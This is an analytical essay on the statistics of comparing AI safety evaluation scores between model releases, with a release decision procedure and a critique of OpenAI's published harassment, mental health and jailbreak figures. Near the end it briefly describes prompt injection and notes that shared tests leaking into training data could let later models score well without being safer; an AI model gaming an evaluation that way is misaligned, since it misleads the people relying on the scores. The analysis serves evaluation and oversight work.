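Kaplan also trained a copy of Qwen on data in which 75% of the answers were harmful. With reasoning on, it scored 1.2 points lower than the copy trained on correct answers, and the 90% interval (−2.9 to +0.9) was within five points either way. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points lower. A non-inferiority result therefore applies only to the settings tested, and a developer should include the lowest reasoning effort that users get in the tests.

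Unlike in the earlier study, Kaplan did not fix the equivalence range before taking the measurements. He had treated five points as "no effect" when planning the experiments but calculated the bounds afterwards. The reasoning-on comparison also used different server instances, which could shift an unmodified model's score by up to about three points, so the true uncertainty is wider than the reported interval.

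An overall score can also miss a decline. In a preliminary run covering seven areas, the model trained on harmful answers scored 2.6 points lower overall, within the noise, but about 18 points lower on declining power and resources. Some of that 18-point drop was probably luck, since Kaplan chose the area for further study partly because its drop was large. The drop was 12 points on new questions. Averaging the areas to avoid multiple comparisons would still have hidden a real change.

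### A decision procedure

1. Before the test, have people outside the release team set a margin for each category, and decide how many prompts to use and whether to allow one extension.
2. Run frozen snapshots of both models on the same prompts, with the same grader and at the settings users get. Include a null comparison and a model known to be worse.
3. Calculate the paired change and its 95% interval for each category. If the plan allows an extension, use 97.5% intervals both times, because two chances to pass would otherwise raise the risk of approving a bad model.
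4. Compare each interval with the margin:

| Interval for the change | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Above the margin's lower limit, and not entirely below zero | Any drop is acceptably small | Release |
| Above the lower limit, but entirely below zero | There is a small, real drop | Publish it, look for the cause and release if the harm is tolerable |
| Crosses the lower limit | The drop may be unacceptable | Read the replies whose verdicts changed, then use the extension |
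| Entirely below the lower limit | The drop is unacceptable | Hold the release and fix the model |

5. If the result is still unclear after the extension, ask the people who set the margin to decide, and state publicly that the test did not rule out an unacceptable drop.
6. Repeat the comparison with a fixed older snapshot to catch gradual declines.

For the model that fell from 81% to 79%, this would mean reading the changed replies and testing more, because the interval crosses −5.

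### What a published comparison should state

- The snapshots, reasoning settings and dates of the runs, and whether the older model's score is new or copied from an earlier report.
- The number of prompts or conversations in each category, the number of runs, and how the prompts were chosen.
- The version of the grader and its rate of agreement with human reviewers on both passes and failures.
- The change in each category with its 95% interval, and whether the comparison was paired.
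- The number of prompts on which each model alone failed, or the raw failure counts for rare events.
- The margin, who set it, when and why.
- The results of the null comparison and the positive control, and the smallest drop that the test could reliably detect.
- The number of categories tested, any correction for multiple comparisons, and the results without it.
- Any change to the prompts, grader or category definitions since the last release.

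## Applying the tests to OpenAI's published scores

The table lists OpenAI's published harassment and mental health scores by model. Each cell gives the score OpenAI first published, followed by any re-reported scores.

| Model | Harassment | Mental health, fixed test | Mental health, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 0.653 (later 0.683) | 0.273 (later 0.251) | |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 0.706 (later 0.745) | 0.926 (later 0.944) | |
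| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 0.836 | 0.883 | 0.818 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | 0.770 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | 0.815 | 0.466 | |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, November 2025 | 0.747 (later 0.749, 0.706) | 0.684 | 0.753 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 0.859 (later 0.810) | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 0.790 | | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 0.822 | | 0.981 (later 0.820) |

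The scores of 0.859 and 0.915 for GPT-5.2 Thinking are the ones OpenAI published at the model's launch. The harassment column stops in April 2026 because OpenAI merged harassment into the hate category that month. OpenAI didn't publish the number of conversations or runs with any of the scores, so a reader can't calculate a p-value.

### How many conversations would each change need?

Without the number of conversations, a reader can still work out how many the test would have needed for a change to be significant. If two models each answer $n$ conversations once and the reader has only their scores, a gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 unpaired standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

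$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times [\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

For example, GPT-5 Instant's October version scored 0.944 on mental health in OpenAI's November card, and GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The variance of one reply is $0.944 \times 0.056 = 0.0529$ for the older model and $0.883 \times 0.117 = 0.1033$ for the newer one, which add up to 0.1562.
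2. The gap is 0.061, and its square is 0.00372.
3. Dividing 0.1562 by 0.00372 gives 42.0, and multiplying by 3.84 gives 161.2.

The drop is therefore significant if the set held at least 162 conversations. Detecting a real drop of that size four times out of five would take about twice as many. Pairing would lower the required number, roughly by half if the correlation between the models is 0.5.

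The scores imply a minimum size for each set. In the November table, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.747 on harassment and the October version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.745, so their unrounded scores were less than 0.003 apart. Because the two results differ by at least one conversation, each conversation changed the score by less than 0.003, and the set held at least 334 conversations. The five mental health scores in the same table require a set of at least 358, and OpenAI has said elsewhere that its mental health set held more than 1,000. Both minimums rest on the same assumptions as the earlier size estimates.

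| Change | Scores | Conversations needed per model | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, GPT-5 Instant, August to October | 0.273 to 0.926 | 3 | Real |
| Mental health, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.684 to 0.915 | 22 | Real |
| Mental health, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.466 to 0.684 | 38 | Real |
| Harassment, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.749 to 0.859 | 99 | Real |
| Mental health, GPT-5 Instant (October) to GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.944 to 0.883 | 162 | Real |
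| Harassment, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.836 to 0.770 | 278 | Probably real |
| Harassment, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.815 to 0.747 | 283 | Probably real |
| Harassment, GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 | 0.790 to 0.822 | 1,172 | Uncertain |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.810 to 0.790 | 3,072 | Unreadable |
| Simulated-user mental health, GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 | 0.985 to 0.981 | 8,023 replies | Unreadable |

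"Real" here means only that chance is a poor explanation for the change on that test. The model may have changed by a different amount in ordinary use, particularly in the first row, where OpenAI built the test set around the older model's failures. The figure of three conversations is too low because the formula relies on an approximation that fails for tiny samples. An exact test would need about eight.

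The two "probably real" rows would have p-values of about 0.03 on a set of 334 conversations. Neither would remain significant after correcting for the number of categories in the tables. But the way OpenAI chose the conversations tends to favour newer models, so a drop is stronger evidence of a real change than a rise of the same size.

I would call the rise from 0.790 to 0.822 uncertain because a paired test could show whether it is real. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.65, that test would need about 410 conversations, not far above the lower limit of 343 for that set. Only OpenAI can run it. The two-point fall before that rise would need more than 1,000 conversations even at the same correlation, so I would not treat it as evidence of a real change.

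### Is GPT-5.5 better on harassment than GPT-5 Thinking?

GPT-5.5 appears to be about 4.8 points better than GPT-5 Thinking, although their published scores are close, at 0.822 in April and 0.815 in November. The test had probably become harder between those cards, because GPT-5.1 Thinking's score fell from 0.747 to 0.706. We can adjust for this by comparing both models with GPT-5.1 Thinking, which was 6.8 points behind GPT-5 Thinking in November and 11.6 points behind GPT-5.5 in April.

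With about 340 conversations, each of those gaps has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's lead runs from −4 to +14 points. The link also assumes that the change in the test affected all models equally, which is doubtful. At most, the scores show that GPT-5.1 Thinking was worse on harassment than its predecessor and that GPT-5.2 Thinking recovered the loss. They show no clear change since then.

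### OpenAI's descriptions of the changes

In November, OpenAI called the 6.8-point harassment drop one of several "light regressions". In December, it wrote that GPT-5.2 Instant generally performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.1 Instant, although the harassment score had fallen 6.6 points and the hate score 9.5 points, from 0.897 to 0.802. The two harassment drops are almost the same size and would take almost the same number of conversations to tell from noise, but OpenAI mentioned only the first. In the December text, OpenAI used the word "regression" when discussing jailbreaks but not when discussing harassment.

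"Slightly worse" also covers changes of very different sizes. The November card uses it for GPT-5.1 Instant's results on mental health and violent content, among others. The violence score fell by 1.5 points, from 0.953 to 0.938, a drop that would need about 1,760 conversations to be statistically significant. The mental health score fell by 6.1 points, and the failure rate roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%.

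OpenAI also described GPT-5.1 Thinking's overall safety as comparable to GPT-5 Thinking's. Most of the differences are small, but the newer model scored lower in 10 of the 13 categories, higher in two and the same in one. If nothing had changed and the categories were independent, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen about 4% of the time. Categories such as hate and harassment overlap, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. The split still suggests a small general decline, which no single category would establish. By the same test, there is no evidence of a general change for GPT-5.5, which scored lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking in six categories and higher in three.

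In March, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 Thinking was generally on par with GPT-5.2 Thinking, with significant improvements on self-harm and nonviolent illicit behaviour. The harassment score fell by two points, which no test of this size could distinguish from zero, so "on par" is a fair description of that change. In April, OpenAI used the phrase again for GPT-5.5 and added that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant". This implies that at least one regression was significant, but OpenAI didn't name the category or the statistical test it had used.

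OpenAI reported in its August update that the teenage-safety tests showed no statistically significant differences between the new models and the GPT-5.5 versions. That can't be right as written. The eating disorders score rose from 0.635 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.808 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A 17-point rise is significant with only about 50 conversations, and the scores in that row imply that the test used at least 334. OpenAI probably meant that no declines were significant.

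### What the asterisks give away

In May 2026 OpenAI began marking statistically significant changes with an asterisk, based on an exact paired McNemar test. GPT-5.5 Instant's drop of 5.1 points on sexual content got an asterisk, but its drop of 7.7 points on hate, which now includes harassment, did not. The larger drop could be less certain only if the two test sets differed in size or in how many verdicts changed.

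If OpenAI used the 5% level, the missing asterisk also puts a rough upper limit on the size of the merged set. GPT-5.3 Instant failed 9.6% of the hate conversations and GPT-5.5 Instant failed 17.3%, which would be about 19 and 35 failures in a set of 200. The p-value is highest if the models failed entirely different conversations, because each shared failure removes one verdict change in each direction and leaves the net loss the same. Even then, a split of 35 to 19 has a p-value of about 0.04, and OpenAI would have marked it. Larger sets would give smaller p-values, so the merged set held fewer than about 200 conversations.

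The old harassment set held at least 334 conversations, so the merged set can't contain all of it. This supports the suspicion, raised by the July scores, that most of the hard harassment conversations were left out of the merged set.

The May card also uses a weaker test for a measure of gender bias. OpenAI reported no meaningful difference between models "as their confidence intervals overlap", although the score had risen from 0.0072 to 0.0101 (lower is better). Overlapping intervals don't establish that there is no meaningful difference, and OpenAI had a better method in the same document.

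### How much the simulated-user tests can show

For the drop from 0.985 to 0.981 in the simulated-user tests, the formula requires about 8,000 independent replies per model. If replies within a conversation were correlated at 0.3, as in the earlier example with 20 replies per conversation, each model would need about 54,000 replies from 2,700 conversations.

OpenAI's statements about significance suggest that its tests are far smaller:

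| Change | Scores | Independent replies needed | Did OpenAI call it significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, GPT-5.5 Instant (June) to GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.967 to 0.901 | 107 | Yes |
| Emotional reliance, GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.995 to 0.963 | 153 | No |
| Emotional reliance, GPT-5.5 Instant (June) to GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.989 to 0.961 | 237 | No |

If the self-harm and emotional reliance tests are about the same size and OpenAI used an ordinary unpaired statistical test at the 5% level, each provides as much information as 107 to 153 independent replies. The earlier example of 50 conversations with 20 replies each was equivalent to about the same number. The estimate is rough because OpenAI doesn't name the statistical test, and the two categories might differ in size or in how strongly replies cluster.

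If the mental health test is similar, it can't reliably detect small changes near the top of the scale. With 150 independent replies, a score of 0.985 would have to fall to about 0.943 for the drop to be significant, which means the share of failing replies would almost quadruple, from 1.5% to 5.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's one-point drop in August, from 0.991 to 0.981, would be significant only with over 1,000 independent replies. Three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant released within a few months scored 0.996, 0.981 and 0.991 on this test, so we can learn little about a model from a one-point change.

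Large changes remain visible. GPT-5.2 Thinking's improvement over GPT-5.1 Thinking, from 0.753 to 0.975, would be significant with 17 independent replies.

### When the live results disagreed

The 6.1-point mental health drop for GPT-5.1 Instant is the clearest decline in the table, although the live A/B test in OpenAI's November card showed a slight improvement. The drop is the stronger evidence because the hard set had more than twice as many conversations as needed to establish it, while OpenAI had only "low statistical confidence" in the improvement.

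OpenAI has since used live results twice more to put an offline decline in context. In May it reported that the emotional reliance score had fallen on the simulated-user test but that it "did not observe an increase" in undesirable responses during online experiments. In August it reported the significant fall in self-harm scores and described live use in almost the same words. In both cards it promised to investigate the disparity.

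How reassuring this is depends on the size of the live tests, which OpenAI doesn't give. By the earlier sample-size formula, reliably detecting a doubling from 5 to 10 failures per 100,000 turns would take about 470,000 turns per group. If the later tests were as small as the ones in November, OpenAI would probably not have observed an increase even if there was one.

GPT-5.1 Instant was worse than its predecessor in long, difficult conversations about delusions, psychosis or mania, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it was better or worse in ordinary ones. OpenAI's next Instant model scored 0.995 on the same test, so the decline didn't last.

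### How an outside reader took the scores

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews the system cards of major AI releases, read the same tables without the calculations above. In *GPT 5.5*, he agreed with OpenAI that the model was on par with GPT-5.4 Thinking on disallowed content. The unpaired test supports this for harassment, if "on par" means no detectable difference. He approved of OpenAI's choice to build the evaluations around the hardest cases, and he didn't ask how many conversations they used.

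On the simulated-user tests, Mowshowitz saw no improvement on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. That is accurate, but the changes differed greatly in size. Mental health fell by 0.4 points, which is negligible. Self-harm fell by four points, from 0.977 to 0.937, so the share of failing replies rose from 2.3% to 6.3%. Distinguishing a drop of that size from noise takes about 196 independent replies, slightly more than the tests seem to provide, so the drop is uncertain, but the test deserves a rerun. OpenAI published the table without commenting on the result.

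Mowshowitz's main complaint was about the metric. OpenAI counts whether a reply violated its policy, but he cares more about whether the reply helped or harmed the user, so more data would not resolve his complaint.

Elsewhere in the review, Mowshowitz noticed a bias that also affects the harassment scores. OpenAI measured factual errors on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by earlier models, which he said should give any new model a small edge. The Production Benchmarks have the same bias, and it alone might explain GPT-5.5's three-point gain.

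Mowshowitz was also stricter than OpenAI about unexplained results. When OpenAI suggested that false positives might explain a rise in fabricated facts, he replied that a developer who hasn't had time to check a flaw in its test has to assume the worst until it does. This rule would produce constant false alarms if applied to every small drop, but it is reasonable for a large one. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, he saw no major safety concerns with GPT-5.2. That view fits the Thinking model's scores better than the Instant model's, which dropped on harassment and hate.

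### Would other developers' tests help?

Mowshowitz found OpenAI's card "stingy" next to Anthropic's and proposed that each lab run every test that any other lab runs. For telling real change from noise, the main benefit would be a second measurement of the same model. If GPT-5.5 had beaten GPT-5.4 Thinking on harassment in both OpenAI's test and one built by Anthropic, the two results together would be stronger evidence of improvement than either alone. A test built by another company would also be less likely to target the older OpenAI model's weak points.

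He gives the example of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page try to take control of the model. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 99.8% on OpenAI's test, which he considered too high for a realistic test, and he compared this with the same model's result in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7. A commenter on his post warned that the more organisations share a test, the more likely it is to leak into the training data of later models. Those models could then score well on the test without being any safer.

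### Intervals in the September 2026 card

OpenAI's reporting has improved since it began naming its significance tests in May. In September, OpenAI printed 95% intervals beside the scores for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. On the prompts about severe violence, GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 38.0% of the time (33.1% to 43.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 48.3% (43.2% to 53.3%). The intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is significant even without pairing.

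An interval also gives the size of the set. The one around 38.0% extends about 4.95 points either way, so the standard error is about 2.5 points. Rearranging the formula for the standard error gives

$$n = \frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{0.0253^2} \approx 370$$

The scores for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models that OpenAI added to the card later that month, are consistent with a set of 400. A reader can therefore check any comparison in the jailbreak table without guessing the set's size from the decimals.

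OpenAI described the results for the hard conversations and the simulated users in words. It wrote that Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations, and that the differences between the smaller GPT-6 models and their predecessors on the simulated-user tests were not statistically significant. Both descriptions have the weakness noted earlier.

If the harassment set held 400 conversations, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 79.0% (75.0% to 83.0%) and GPT-5.5 scored 82.2% (78.4% to 86.0%). Few readers would have taken the difference for progress if OpenAI had printed these overlapping intervals in April. To find out whether it was progress, readers would also need to know how many conversations only GPT-5.4 Thinking failed and how many only GPT-5.5 failed. OpenAI must have both counts if it kept the graded replies.
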